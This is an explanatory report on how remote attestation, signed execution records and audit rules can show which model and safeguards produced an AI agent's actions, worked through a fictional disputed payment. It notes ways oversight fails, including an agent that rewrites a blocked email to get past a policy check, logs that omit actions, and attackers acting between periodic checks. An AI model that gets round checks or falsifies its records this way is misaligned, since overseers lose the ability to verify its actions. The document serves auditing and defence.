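# What remote attestation and signed execution records can prove about where and how an AI system ran

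## How attestation and execution records work

In remote attestation, a machine gives a distant party signed evidence of its hardware and software state. An execution record is a log or receipt of what an AI system did during a run. Both matter to people who depend on an AI system that somebody else operates. When a company sends a request to a provider's servers, it gets back text or an action such as a payment. The output alone doesn't show which model produced it, on which machine, or with which safeguards switched on, so without other evidence the company has to take the provider's word for these things.

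Remote attestation has uses outside AI. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank's system that refuses to transact with a machine in an unknown state, and a manufacturer that releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only to a device that passes attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, released the document as RFC 9334. It is an informational text that supplies common names for the parties and messages in an attestation system but prescribes no protocol.

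### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line message or a model file of several hundred gigabytes. The same input always produces the same hash, changing a single bit produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Someone who has a file's hash can therefore check whether a copy is identical to the original, but can't work out from the hash what the file does.

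A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and signs with it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with the private key and that the data has not changed since. This establishes where a statement came from, but a false statement can still have a valid signature.

The checker also has to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The issuer's own key may be certified by a higher issuer, forming a chain. The checker follows this chain to a key already stored and trusted, called the trust anchor. In attestation, this is usually a key of the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia. The checker must verify every link and confirm that no issuer has revoked a certificate in the chain.

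### The protected environment and its measurement

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read and change the memory of every program. The hypervisor, the software that divides a cloud company's machine among many customers, can do the same to every virtual machine. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from all software outside it, including the operator's own. The processor encrypts the environment's memory, so even an administrator with full control of the host can't read it. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, names Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA as the prominent implementations. TDX and SEV-SNP can each protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. This suits AI services because a model server can run inside one with its operating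 system and libraries.

The isolation keeps outsiders out but does not protect against faults in the software inside. Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that NEAR AI, a company that sells AI inference (running a trained model to get outputs) in such environments, reported that an attacker had exploited a flaw in its model-serving software in November 2026. The flawed code was running inside the protected environment.

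A remote party cannot see whether the isolation exists or what is running behind it, so the machine takes measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or data, taken when the machine loads it. Birkholz and colleagues illustrate the process with a device that starts in three layers: code in read-only memory, a bootloader, and an operating system kernel. The read-only code hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader does the same for the kernel. The kernel could then hash an application. A tampered kernel cannot hide its own hash, because the bootloader takes the hash before the kernel runs. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it.

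Many machines collect these hashes in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or its virtual equivalent. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the module's measurement registers. It can only extend a register, by the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ h)

where H is the hash function, h is the hash of the component about to start, and ‖ means that the two strings are joined end to end. If the register starts at zero and the machine loads three components, the register ends up holding H(H(H(0 ‖ h₁) ‖ h₂) ‖ h₃). A different component, or the same components in a different order, gives a different final value. The TPM collects nothing by itself, however, so its registers are only as reliable as the software that feeds them. In a confidential virtual machine the processor's security firmware takes the first measurement, over the initial contents of the virtual machine's memory.

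A measurement describes what the machine loaded, but only the parts that somebody arranged to measure. If the system measures the operating system but not the model file, the hash will be the same whichever model is on the disk.

### The roles and messages of RFC 9334

Birkholz and colleagues define roles, and one machine or company can fill several of them at once.

The attester is the machine whose state is being checked. It contains a target environment, which is the software being examined, and an attesting environment, which measures that software and signs the result. The two must be isolated from each other because software that could reach the signing key could forge a clean report about itself. Some machines contain several attesters. For example, an AI server's main processor and graphics processor (GPU) may each produce signed measurements. Someone who checks only the main processor's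 measurements learns nothing about the state of the GPU, which did most of the computing.

The attester produces evidence, a set of claims about its state. With a trusted execution environment, the evidence is an attestation report, a signed document that contains the measurement and details such as the firmware version. Engineers also call this report a quote.

An endorsement is a signed statement by a manufacturer or operator about the hardware or its keys. It is typically a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the chip. Birkholz and colleagues warn against inferring too much from an endorsement. For example, a company that wants to admit only its own laptops cannot identify them from an endorsement that covers every healthy laptop from the same maker. Similarly, proof that a server has a genuine AMD processor does not show whose server it is.

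A reference value is the measurement that a verifier expects from approved software. The software's maker often supplies it. The verifier may require an exact match or accept any value in a list or range. An attacker who can change the reference values can make bad software pass without touching the hardware.

The verifier checks the attestation report against reference values and endorsements, following a written set of rules called the appraisal policy. It then produces and signs the attestation result, which can be a simple yes or no or a longer list of findings.

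The relying party applies its own policy to that result and decides, for instance, whether to send confidential data, release a key or accept an instruction. It doesn't need to understand each manufacturer's format, but it depends on the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, "a choice one makes about another system," from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system itself. The choice of verifier matters in a dispute. If a vendor runs both the attester and the verifier and hands over only the signed result, its customer is still taking the vendor's word. The customer is better off with the attestation report itself, which any competent third party can check again.

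### One exchange, from nonce to decision

An old attestation report keeps its valid signature, so an operator could save one while the machine was in good order, change the software, and then present the old report. The usual defence is a nonce, a random number that the challenger picks and the attester cannot predict. Birkholz and colleagues describe one version of the exchange as follows.

1. The relying party asks the verifier for a nonce. The verifier generates one and remembers when.
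2. The relying party passes the nonce on to the attester.
3. The attester puts the nonce and its measurements into an attestation report and signs the whole.
4. The relying party receives the report and forwards it, unread, to the verifier.
5. The verifier follows the certificates up to the manufacturer's trust anchor, checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it issued, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
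6. The verifier returns a signed attestation result, which may state how long the result remains valid.
7. The relying party checks the result against its own policy and then acts or refuses.

The relying party also sets a time limit. If it passed on the nonce at time t₁ and acts at time t₂, then t₂ − t₁ must be below the limit. Both times come from its own clock, so clocks on different machines don't need to be synchronized. This is convenient because many trusted execution environments lack a trustworthy clock of their own.

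Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the background-check model, after the way an employer contacts a job applicant's former employer. In their passport model, the attester first gets a result from the verifier, then presents it to any number of relying parties.

A matching nonce proves that the attester signed the report after the challenger generated the nonce. It does not show when the machine took the measurements, which may have been at startup weeks earlier, and the machine's state can change a moment after signing. A challenge issued today yields evidence about the machine today, so judging a run from last spring requires a report that someone obtained at the time and kept.

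*confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), written for the software company sol pbc, describes a small commercial example of this exchange, a journal application that can send work to a model on confidential hardware in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The application on the customer's device is both verifier and relying party. Before it sends any content, it checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh signed statement from the virtual TPM of what the machine booted, and the GPU's evidence against Nvidia's root keys. It also rejects processor firmware below a minimum version. If any check fails, it sends nothing. The company builds the reference values into the open-source release that the customer installs, so it cannot change them without publicly releasing a new version. The design is strong, but customers who don't read the source code are relying on someone else having done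 so.

A successful exchange also does not show whether the system did its work well. Bicakci, who proposes attestation for AI systems that help score grant applications, stresses that it does not certify that a decision is good.

### Execution records, build provenance and authorisation

An attestation report identifies what a machine loaded, but disputes are usually about what the system then did, which is what execution records document. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes a fairly complete kind of execution record, a signed, append-only record of an AI agent's action, its inputs and tool calls, who authorised it, and the outcome. The weakness, as Sokolov points out, is that the operator's own software fills in every field. The record could be well formed and correctly signed even if the operator had swapped the model or disabled a safety filter.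 The hardware evidence can expose such a change if the machine measured the part that was changed, but it does not record the agent's action.

The third kind of evidence is build provenance, a signed record of which source code and build process produced a piece of software. A measurement that matches the reference value shows that the machine loaded the expected software. But the measurement is only a string of bits, so build provenance is needed to connect that software to source code that people can read.

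Each kind answers a different question:

- Remote attestation: what software did this machine load, and on what hardware?
- Execution records: what did the system do during the run?
- Build provenance: from what source, and by what process, did the software come?

A fourth question is whether someone with the authority to permit the action did so, and none of the three answers it alone. An execution record may name an approver, but the operator's software entered that name along with the rest of the record. Proving permission requires a grant, which is a recorded permission from the person entitled to give it.

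### Who offers attested AI inference in late 2026

Cloud companies have offered hardware that supports attestation for some time, but most large AI services do not yet give their customers the resulting evidence. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use. It places attested inference in the second of four grades, "near-term", which means that the technology exists and integration should take roughly two to three years. Ansari found that Google Cloud offers confidential virtual machines and an attestation service, that Amazon's cloud offers isolated environments called Nitro Enclaves, and that Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs support confidential computing. A company that rents such hardware and runs its own model on it can obtain attestation reports. Ansari found that a company calling a model through Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock could not,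 and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented a confidential inference product. Ansari attributes this gap to the vendors' product decisions.

Ansari's vendor documents date from 22 May 2026, and the OpenAI entry is already out of date. OpenAI presented its Private Intelligence framework on 29 September. On 25 November it began testing one part, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*. The product is in alpha and has no public price, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). Anthropic has described a design in a white paper, but *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open system of the same type, notes that it came without a deployable implementation. In September, before OpenAI's test began, the Canadian company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, which gives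 each customer a separate installation. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the company plans to publish the serving software so that outside auditors can examine it.

Some smaller providers already market themselves on attestation. Phala's *Private Inference* page advertises a signed receipt with every response, which the customer can check against a fresh attestation. Agar's *Private AI inference*, on the Chutes site, describes the company's hardware-attested computing, which it offers through an interface compatible with OpenAI's. Miller estimates that providers using trusted execution environments handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) that pass each day through OpenRouter, a service that distributes requests among AI providers.

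Consumer services are further along in deployment, but they are not always more open. Apple uses Private Cloud Compute in production for Apple Intelligence. *OpenPcc* describes Google's Private AI Compute as hard to verify because Google has released neither the source code nor a compiled program to inspect.

Even a provider that sells attested inference may not have used it for a given request. Phala's page lists OpenRouter as a live partner, but Miller reports that OpenRouter disconnected Phala in November 2026 after an investigation into leaked prompts. The breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

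## Stating the claim so that evidence can settle it

In this fictional dispute, a company hires a vendor to run its purchasing agent, an AI system that orders and pays for goods. On 14 May 2026 at 09:31 UTC, the agent paid a supplier €48,000. The vendor says that model version 4.2 made the payment in a confidential virtual machine in Frankfurt, that the model was unmodified, that its payment filter (a program meant to stop improper payments) was on, and that the company's finance manager had approved the payment. The company disputes all of this.

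The vendor's statement contains eight claims, and evidence for one may not support another. The machine could be genuine and in Frankfurt even though nobody approved the payment. Some of the wording also needs to be more exact before anyone looks for evidence. "Unmodified" requires a reference copy of version 4.2 for comparison. "Filter on" may mean that the machine had loaded the filter, or that the filter examined this payment and let it through. "Frankfurt" may mean a building in the city or a cloud company's name for a region. The finance manager may have approved this payment, or only the purchase order behind it.

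### Eight claims and their records

| Claim | Record that could settle it | Who writes the record |
|---|---|---|
| Code: the machine ran the approved release of the agent's software | Attestation report, plus build provenance that links the expected measurement to source code | The processor; the build service |
| Model: the weights were those of version 4.2 | Hash of the weights, taken as the machine loaded them, and the hash published earlier for version 4.2 | The measured software; the model's developer |
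| Filter: the payment filter examined this payment | Signed entry that ties the filter's decision to this payment | The measured software that contains the filter |
| Machine: it was a genuine confidential virtual machine | Attestation report and the certificates behind its signing key | The processor; its manufacturer |
| Place: the machine was in Frankfurt | Signed statement of where this particular machine stands | The data-centre operator |
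| Time: the payment took place at 09:31 UTC | Payment entry, and an outside time stamp on the vendor's record | The bank; a time-stamping service |
| Output: this machine produced this payment instruction | Attestation report that includes a hash of the instruction, and the instruction that the bank received | The processor; the bank |
| Approval: the finance manager approved the payment beforehand | Grant that names the supplier and the amount | The authorisation server, which issues permissions |

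Researchers have published designs for several of these records. *KNOX* (2026) describes a signed record that covers the hash of a model's weights and the model's input and output, so that nobody can substitute another model undetected. For the filter, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) puts the agent inside a measured program that contains the safety check and handles everything going in and out. Each response comes with a fresh attestation report containing a hash of the user's input and the response. In a small test of the output row, Sokolov presented a forged outcome with a valid attestation report. The check rejected it, although the test used a software TPM, not a real chip.

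Even a good record has limits. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a measurement is evidence of harmless code only if someone has audited the source and others can rebuild it and get the same measurement. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, lists the limits of each kind of evidence. For instance, an outside time stamp shows that a record existed no later than the stamp, but not when the event happened.

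The vendor also has more influence over these records than the table shows. It supplies the measured software, so the entries for the model and the filter can be trusted only if someone else has examined the code behind the measurement. If the vendor also runs the authorisation server, it produces the evidence that it had permission. The problem is worse in ordinary agent software. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness, the program that runs the model and calls its tools, wrote the record.

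### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, start from the claim and only then turn to the logs. They call a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict. Applied to the vendor's claim about the approval, these could be:

- **Policy and version.** The customer's payment rules as they stood on 14 May 2026. Suppose that they require the finance manager to approve each payment in advance, naming the supplier and the amount.
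- **Scope.** The single payment of €48,000 at 09:31 UTC. For a general claim, the scope would be a class of actions and a period.
- **Obtainable records with named writers.** The grant log, from the authorisation server, and the payment entry, from the bank.
- **Decision rule.** The evidence supports the claim if the grant log holds a matching grant that was valid at 09:31. It contradicts the claim if the log is complete for the period in which the manager could have given a grant and holds none that matches. In any other case the claim is undecidable.

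A claim such as "our agent is safe" does not meet this definition, whatever the logs show. Other claims must be narrowed to meet it. Zhao and colleagues take a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email" and rewrite it to cover only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, under version 3 of a stated policy. The new claim also allows one approval to cover a batch of emails. A customer might have wanted the broader promise, but the narrower one can be checked.

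Fixing the decision rule first also protects both sides. Otherwise, the vendor could see which records survived and define "approved" to fit them, and the customer could demand a kind of record it knew the vendor had never kept.

The records have to come from the run itself. A settings page with the payment filter enabled shows how someone configured the agent, but not what happened at 09:31. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can settle a question only if it contains the facts the answer depends on. An entry showing that an agent used its authority to pay does not show whether that authority was valid at the time. To show that, the record must also state who gave the authority, what it allowed, when it applied and whether anyone had withdrawn it. Janssen presents these fields as a minimum, because a record that has them all can still be false.

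Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao and colleagues note that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who would have to write them. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and whether it covers a given agent depends on what the agent is for.

### Supported, contradicted, undecidable

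Zhao and colleagues define three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a stated policy.

- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions met the policy.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one authenticated action in scope broke the policy. If the breach consists of something missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
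- **Undecidable:** neither condition holds. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

The completeness condition prevents the common error of treating a missing record as proof that an event never happened. In one constructed example, an agent's log names no grant of permission for an email, and a storage migration has destroyed the authorisation server's log for that hour. Someone may still have given permission, so Zhao and colleagues treat the email as undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. Whether a vendor should bear the consequences of losing its logs is a matter for the contract or a court.

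Their earlier paper, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), applied a similar test to one action at a time, which suits a dispute over one payment. It proved that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, compliance is undecidable, however many other events are in the log. For example, if the approval entries omit the amount, ten thousand of them won't show whether the finance manager agreed to €48,000.

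### Why identical records force "undecidable"

Zhao and colleagues explain in Lemma 1 when reading the same records more carefully cannot help. They define a world as one possible history of the period, including the records it left behind. A decision rule uses only the records, and it is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

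The lemma is that if two possible worlds left identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The rule is applied to the same records in each world, so it must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true.

For any of the eight claims, a reviewer can ask whether the records would look different if the claim were false. In the payment filter example, the vendor's software might write "filter passed" for every payment, even after an engineer has switched the filter off. If the vendor's log is the only record, no expert can tell from it whether the filter examined a payment. A measurement that includes the filter's settings could help, because it would change if the filter were switched off.

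### One exception against every case

Suppose the vendor also advertises that a finance manager approves every payment its agent makes. This general claim is much easier to contradict than to support.

Proposition 1 of Zhao and colleagues describes a case in which the records contradict the claim. The policy requires a grant for each action, the records show an action in scope, and a grant log that is complete for the relevant period contains no grant for it. Under their assumptions about who writes accurate records, the action must have happened and the complete log would have contained any grant, so the claim is false in every world that fits the records. In their worked case, a single email with an on-screen confirmation but no grant contradicts the claim about a whole month.

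Supporting the claim takes much more evidence than refuting it. Even if the reviewer matches 399 payments to 399 grants, a 400th payment without a grant would make the claim false. The reviewer needs evidence that would have revealed such a payment. Zhao and colleagues prove that the vendor's own log cannot provide it, even with signatures and hash chains. A bank statement could, if the agent can pay only from that account.

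*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) estimates the number of missing actions with capture-recapture, a method that infers the size of a hidden population from the overlap between several incomplete counts. When the logs shared exact identifiers, the estimated range contained the true number about 95% of the time. That fell to 19% when the chance of losing a record depended on the action, and nothing in the output revealed the failure. A vendor that hid its improper payments would create this dependence, so the method is a poor substitute for an independent record in a dispute.

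For the €48,000 payment alone, the reviewer doesn't need to account for the agent's other payments, but earlier attempts at the same payment still matter. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that, after a policy check blocked its email, changed the text and tried again. A log of only the final email would not show whether the agent had worked around the check. Similarly, the filter may have passed the €48,000 payment only after rejecting an earlier version.

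### If the independent writer is wrong

These results rest on a simple model of who can be trusted. Zhao and colleagues assume that:

- the audited party, here the vendor, may leave actions out of its records but never records an action that it did not take;
- an independent writer is outside the vendor's control and accurately records whatever passes through it, and the vendor cannot alter or forge its records;
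- an approval under a signed-in account came from the holder of that account;
- a complete record contains every event of its kind in its period.

Proposition 1 fails without an accurate independent writer. If the finance manager gave a grant and the authorisation server failed to store it, the rule would wrongly contradict the vendor. If someone else used the manager's login, the rule could wrongly support the vendor. Lemma 1 still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on anyone's accuracy. Allowing for inaccurate writers only adds possible worlds, which makes more claims undecidable.

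This assumption may not hold in the payment dispute. If the customer runs the authorisation server, the customer is independent of the vendor but would benefit if the grant disappeared. A copy of the grant log that an outside party held before the dispute began would be much better evidence than one the customer exports afterwards. The vendor can't solve the problem by having another of its own agents check the first. In the worst case modelled in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), an internal audit that relies on the same family of AI models and the provider's own logs finds nothing.

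A record that bears an outsider's name may not come from that outsider. The auditor EY said it had seen statements for accounts in the Philippines that supposedly held money belonging to Wirecard, a German payments company. The banks later told EY that the statements were spurious (Fortune, 2020), and a special audit could not confirm that $2.1 billion had ever existed. In the payment dispute, the reviewer should get the payment entry directly from the bank, not from a copy in the vendor's file.

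Checks on a record's format won't catch this sort of falsehood. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) tested 164 variants of three invented decision records, each variant with one defect. An automatic check of their structure rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others, including a complete but false record.

### What the method takes from auditing

Much of this comes from established audit practice. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* sets rules for professionals who check statements other than ordinary financial accounts. Before accepting the work, they must establish that the criteria are suitable and that they should be able to obtain the necessary evidence. Zhao and colleagues use the policy and its version as the criteria, and records with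 named writers as the evidence.

They also borrow the distinction between occurrence and completeness. AUASB's *ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2020), the Australian edition of an international standard, defines occurrence to mean that the recorded events happened, and completeness to mean that the record contains every event it should. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains that the two tests run in opposite directions. To test occurrence in the vendor's log, a reviewer picks entries from the log and looks for them in the bank's records. To test completeness, the reviewer starts with the bank's records and looks for each of the agent's payments in the log. The occurrence test cannot find a payment that the vendor left out of the log.

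The method leaves out parts of auditing such as sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter). Zhao and colleagues say their verdicts are not professional assurance opinions. Their rule is strict, so a single unapproved payment of €5 would contradict a claim that every payment was approved.

Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method. They constructed the email case for teaching and ran no agent. To test the method, they propose planting known violations in a full set of records, deleting some fields or whole logs, and counting how often reviewers reach the right verdict, including "undecidable". Dai and colleagues have tested one part of the method, the second writer. They compared agents' records with a ledger kept outside the harness. The comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. They did not test whether reviewers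 who follow the whole method judge claims correctly.

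## Checking an attestation report

Several of the vendor's claims about the payment depend on an attestation report, so a fault in the report weakens all of them. The checks start with the signature, because without a valid signature, anyone could have written the rest of the report.

### The fields of an AMD SEV-SNP report

AMD publishes the format of the report that its SEV-SNP processors produce. A small security processor inside the chip assembles the report and signs it. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains how a product called Contrast, which runs packaged applications in confidential virtual machines, uses the fields. These are the most important ones:

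| Field | Contents | Who supplies the value |
|---|---|---|
| SIGNATURE | Signature over the first 672 bytes of the report | Security processor |
| CHIP_ID | Identifier of this one processor | Security processor |
| REPORTED_TCB | Firmware version that determines the signing key | Host, up to the version installed |
| LAUNCH_TCB | Firmware version when the virtual machine started | Security processor |
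| POLICY | Conditions for running the virtual machine, such as whether the host may debug it | Whoever configures the launch |
| MEASUREMENT | Hash of the virtual machine's initial memory | Security processor |
| HOST_DATA | Data added at launch, such as the hash of a policy file | Host |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes of any content | Software in the virtual machine |

The signature covers all of these fields, but they are not equally reliable. The security processor computes MEASUREMENT itself. It copies HOST_DATA and REPORT_DATA into the report without interpreting them, so it will sign a false statement if the software in the virtual machine puts one in REPORT_DATA.

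### Signature, revocation and firmware version

The security processor signs the report with a key that it derives from a secret unique to the chip and from the version numbers of its firmware. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains that AMD certifies that key for one physical processor at one firmware level. The certificate chain runs from this certificate through an intermediate certificate for the product family to AMD's root certificate. The verifier must already have the root certificate from AMD, because a vendor that supplied both the report and the root could have forged the whole chain. The verifier must also reject unsigned reports, because AMD's firmware can be set to fill the signature field with zeros instead of signing.

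The verifier checks the certificate chain against AMD's published list of revoked certificates. Under the procedure in Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, operators of machines without internet access store the list in advance, so somebody has to keep the copy up to date. Even a current list can miss a compromised signing key, which lets anyone who has it forge a report. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) reported in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* that AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for processors whose signing keys were available online.

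The firmware version matters because the firmware takes the launch measurement and signs the report. An attacker who controls old, faulty firmware can put any version number in the report, so the verifier reads the version from the certificate instead. Firmware can derive the signing keys for its own version and lower ones, but not for higher ones, so old firmware can't sign with a key that AMD certified for a newer version. The verifier then checks that the report gives the same version as the certificate and that this version is no lower than the minimum it accepts. It should also check LAUNCH_TCB, because if the operator updated the firmware after the virtual machine started, the launch measurement still came from the old version.

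The minimum acceptable firmware version rises as AMD fixes flaws, and the fixes don't reach every product at once. According to AMD's security bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released a fix for its EPYC 9005 server processors on 10 November 2025 and for the embedded version on 13 April 2026. A reviewer of a past run should use the current revocation list and current knowledge of firmware flaws, because a flaw announced after the run may already have been in the machine during it.

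### Debug setting and measurements

The verifier next checks whether POLICY allows debugging. If it does, the host can use AMD's firmware debug commands to decrypt and encrypt the virtual machine's memory, so the virtual machine is not isolated from the host even if the hardware is genuine and the measurement matches. A verifier should reject such a report from any production system.

POLICY also controls other security settings, such as whether the virtual machine may run on a host whose processor cores each run two threads at once. Hess and colleagues recommended that WhatsApp's app require eight settings. Meta enforces three of them and said its operating system kernel did not yet support the rest.

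The verifier then turns to the launch measurement. As the host loads the virtual machine, the security processor updates this value for each page, a fixed-size block of memory:

new value = H(old value ‖ page ‖ page metadata)

The verifier compares the final MEASUREMENT value with a reference value, which should come from a documented build of the approved software. A match verifies only the contents of the measured memory pages. In the Contrast system, those pages contain the operating system kernel, its startup files and its command line. A separate policy, whose hash is in HOST_DATA, controls which applications may run. A verifier that checks MEASUREMENT but ignores HOST_DATA could therefore accept the approved operating system with unapproved applications.

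Measurements of software that loads after launch go in other registers. An Intel TDX report has four of these registers in addition to its launch measurement. An AMD report has none, so the service described in Cohere's *Remote Attestation* adds the registers of a virtual TPM, and the verifier has to confirm that the virtual TPM belongs to the virtual machine in the AMD report. If the operator supplies a log of what the machine loaded, the verifier can recompute the register values from it. If a log entry is missing or altered, the recomputed values won't match the registers.

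### Report data and the nonce

REPORT_DATA is too small for most documents, so software usually puts a hash there. Contrast stores a hash of the verifier's nonce and the public key for the connection to the virtual machine. The verifier computes the same hash from the nonce it sent and the key it sees on the connection, and rejects the report if the hashes differ. Including the key makes it harder to pass off another machine's valid report as this machine's.

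The host can also request a report, but the firmware then fills REPORT_DATA with zeros, so the report cannot be used to answer a challenge. If an archived report does contain a nonce, the nonce is evidence of when the report was made only if the challenger recorded when it issued that nonce.

### Adding the GPU

The AMD report does not cover the server's GPUs, so the verifier has to check them separately. Hess and colleagues describe how to do this for Nvidia's GPUs. The verifier traces the GPU's identity certificate to Nvidia's root, confirms that it has not expired and that Nvidia has not revoked it, and compares the GPU's measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) adds a minimum driver version and proof that the GPU's memory encryption is on. A server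 with eight GPUs must produce eight reports, and the whole server fails the check if any one of them fails.

Valid reports from a processor and a GPU may still come from different machines. A vendor could present the processor report from the server that handled a request together with the GPU report from another, idle server. Spina and colleagues therefore require the nonces in the two reports to come from the same inputs, for example the verifier's challenge and a hash of the connection's public key. The verifier can then recompute the GPU's nonce and compare it with the one in the GPU report.

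A shared nonce shows that both chips answered the same challenge, but the chips could be in different buildings. To know that the model ran on the attested GPU, a reader also has to rely on the measured software in the virtual machine to check the GPU it is connected to and stop if the check fails.

WhatsApp's servers originally switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never checked its report, so a device posing as an Nvidia GPU could have received users' data. Meta changed the virtual machine to check the GPUs before starting the main service. The processor's report is now indirect evidence about the GPUs, because it identifies software that would not have started without valid GPU reports.

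### Appraising the report or accepting a token

A reader can run these checks or accept a signed token from a service that has run them. Cohere uses both methods, depending on the processor.

On AMD machines, a Cohere program in the customer's own network sends the nonce, receives the raw report and appraises it. The program sends the GPU's evidence to an Nvidia service, so the customer has to trust Nvidia to run that service correctly as well as to make sound chips. On Intel machines, Intel Trust Authority appraises the report against a policy. If the report passes, the service issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes and contains the policy's name and hash. Cohere's program then checks Intel's signature on the token. The customer has to trust Intel's service, but Intel will also supply attestation evidence for the software that issued a token, which gives some protection against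 a dishonest operator.

Cohere says that Nvidia is the only outside verifier on the AMD route. Cohere also wrote the program that checks the reports, and a faulty program could accept a bad report. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) examines this dependence on verification code, which has to read data that an attacker may have written. Existing verifiers also load a separate plug-in for each kind of hardware, so a bug in one plug-in can compromise the results for every kind. TrustMee isolates each plug-in and puts its hash in the signed result, so a reader can tell which code checked the report. For AMD reports, this added less than 3 milliseconds when the cryptography ran outside the isolated plug-in.

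Spina and colleagues compare what each method asks the reader to trust:

- If the reader checks the chain up to the chip maker's root directly, no outside service is involved.
- If a cloud company checks the report and issues a token, the reader also trusts the cloud company.
- If the chip maker runs the checking service, the reader trusts it as an operator as well as a manufacturer.

The best method for checking an attestation report depends on whom the reader has reason to distrust, such as a cloud company on the other side of a dispute.

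A token may also cover less than the reader assumes. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for verifiers' results, defines four grades for each aspect of a machine: affirming, warning, contraindicated and none. "None" means the verifier made no finding, perhaps because it could not interpret part of a combined processor and GPU report. Good grades for the processor are therefore no evidence about a GPU graded "none". It is best to keep the raw report with the token, because a later reviewer cannot apply a stricter policy to the token alone.

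### State at launch and repeated attestation

Cohere says its checks at each session reflect the environment's current state. That is true of the firmware version and any registers the system keeps updating. But the launch measurement is taken at startup, so it would be the same even if an attacker had since taken over the running software.

Spina and colleagues propose repeating the checks throughout the run. Their framework, a May 2026 draft from the American research organisation MITRE and two companies, covers the hardware platform, the software image and the system's behaviour while running. Evidence about behaviour includes hashes of important kernel tables, a list of loaded kernel modules, and records of new programs and outgoing connections. By default, the system collects this evidence every 60 seconds, and an authorised party can demand an extra check at any time. If the machine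 sends nothing for twice the interval, its status becomes "fail". After a restart, it must pass all the checks again.

A shorter interval narrows the gap between checks but does not close it. If checks at 09:30:30 and 09:31:30 both find the kernel tables unaltered, someone could still have altered them after the first check and restored them before the second, and a payment at 09:31:00 could have been made while they were altered. A register that software can only extend is better evidence, because restoring the software does not restore the register's old value. But the register records only the events that the system measures, and an attacker who controls the kernel may be able to stop the measuring.

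Spina and colleagues also acknowledge that hashes of kernel tables miss some ways of redirecting the kernel's functions, and that monitoring behaviour misses an attacker who stays within the normal pattern. The framework's appraising program runs inside or next to the protected environment and sends out only its signed verdict. This protects private data and avoids exporting gigabytes of memory, but in a later dispute an outside reviewer may receive a "pass" for 09:31 without the evidence behind it. MITRE's draft is a specification, and its open-source reference implementation was still to come in May 2026.

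### The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta built Private Processing so that an AI model could summarise WhatsApp messages without Meta's staff being able to read them. The messages go to confidential virtual machines that run on AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs. The WhatsApp app checks the virtual machines' attestation report before it sends anything. Before launch, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses.

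Six consultants worked on the audit from 3 to 28 February 2025. They spent two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had the source code and access to running machines, and they treated Meta's own engineers as possible attackers. They did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's and Nvidia's firmware.

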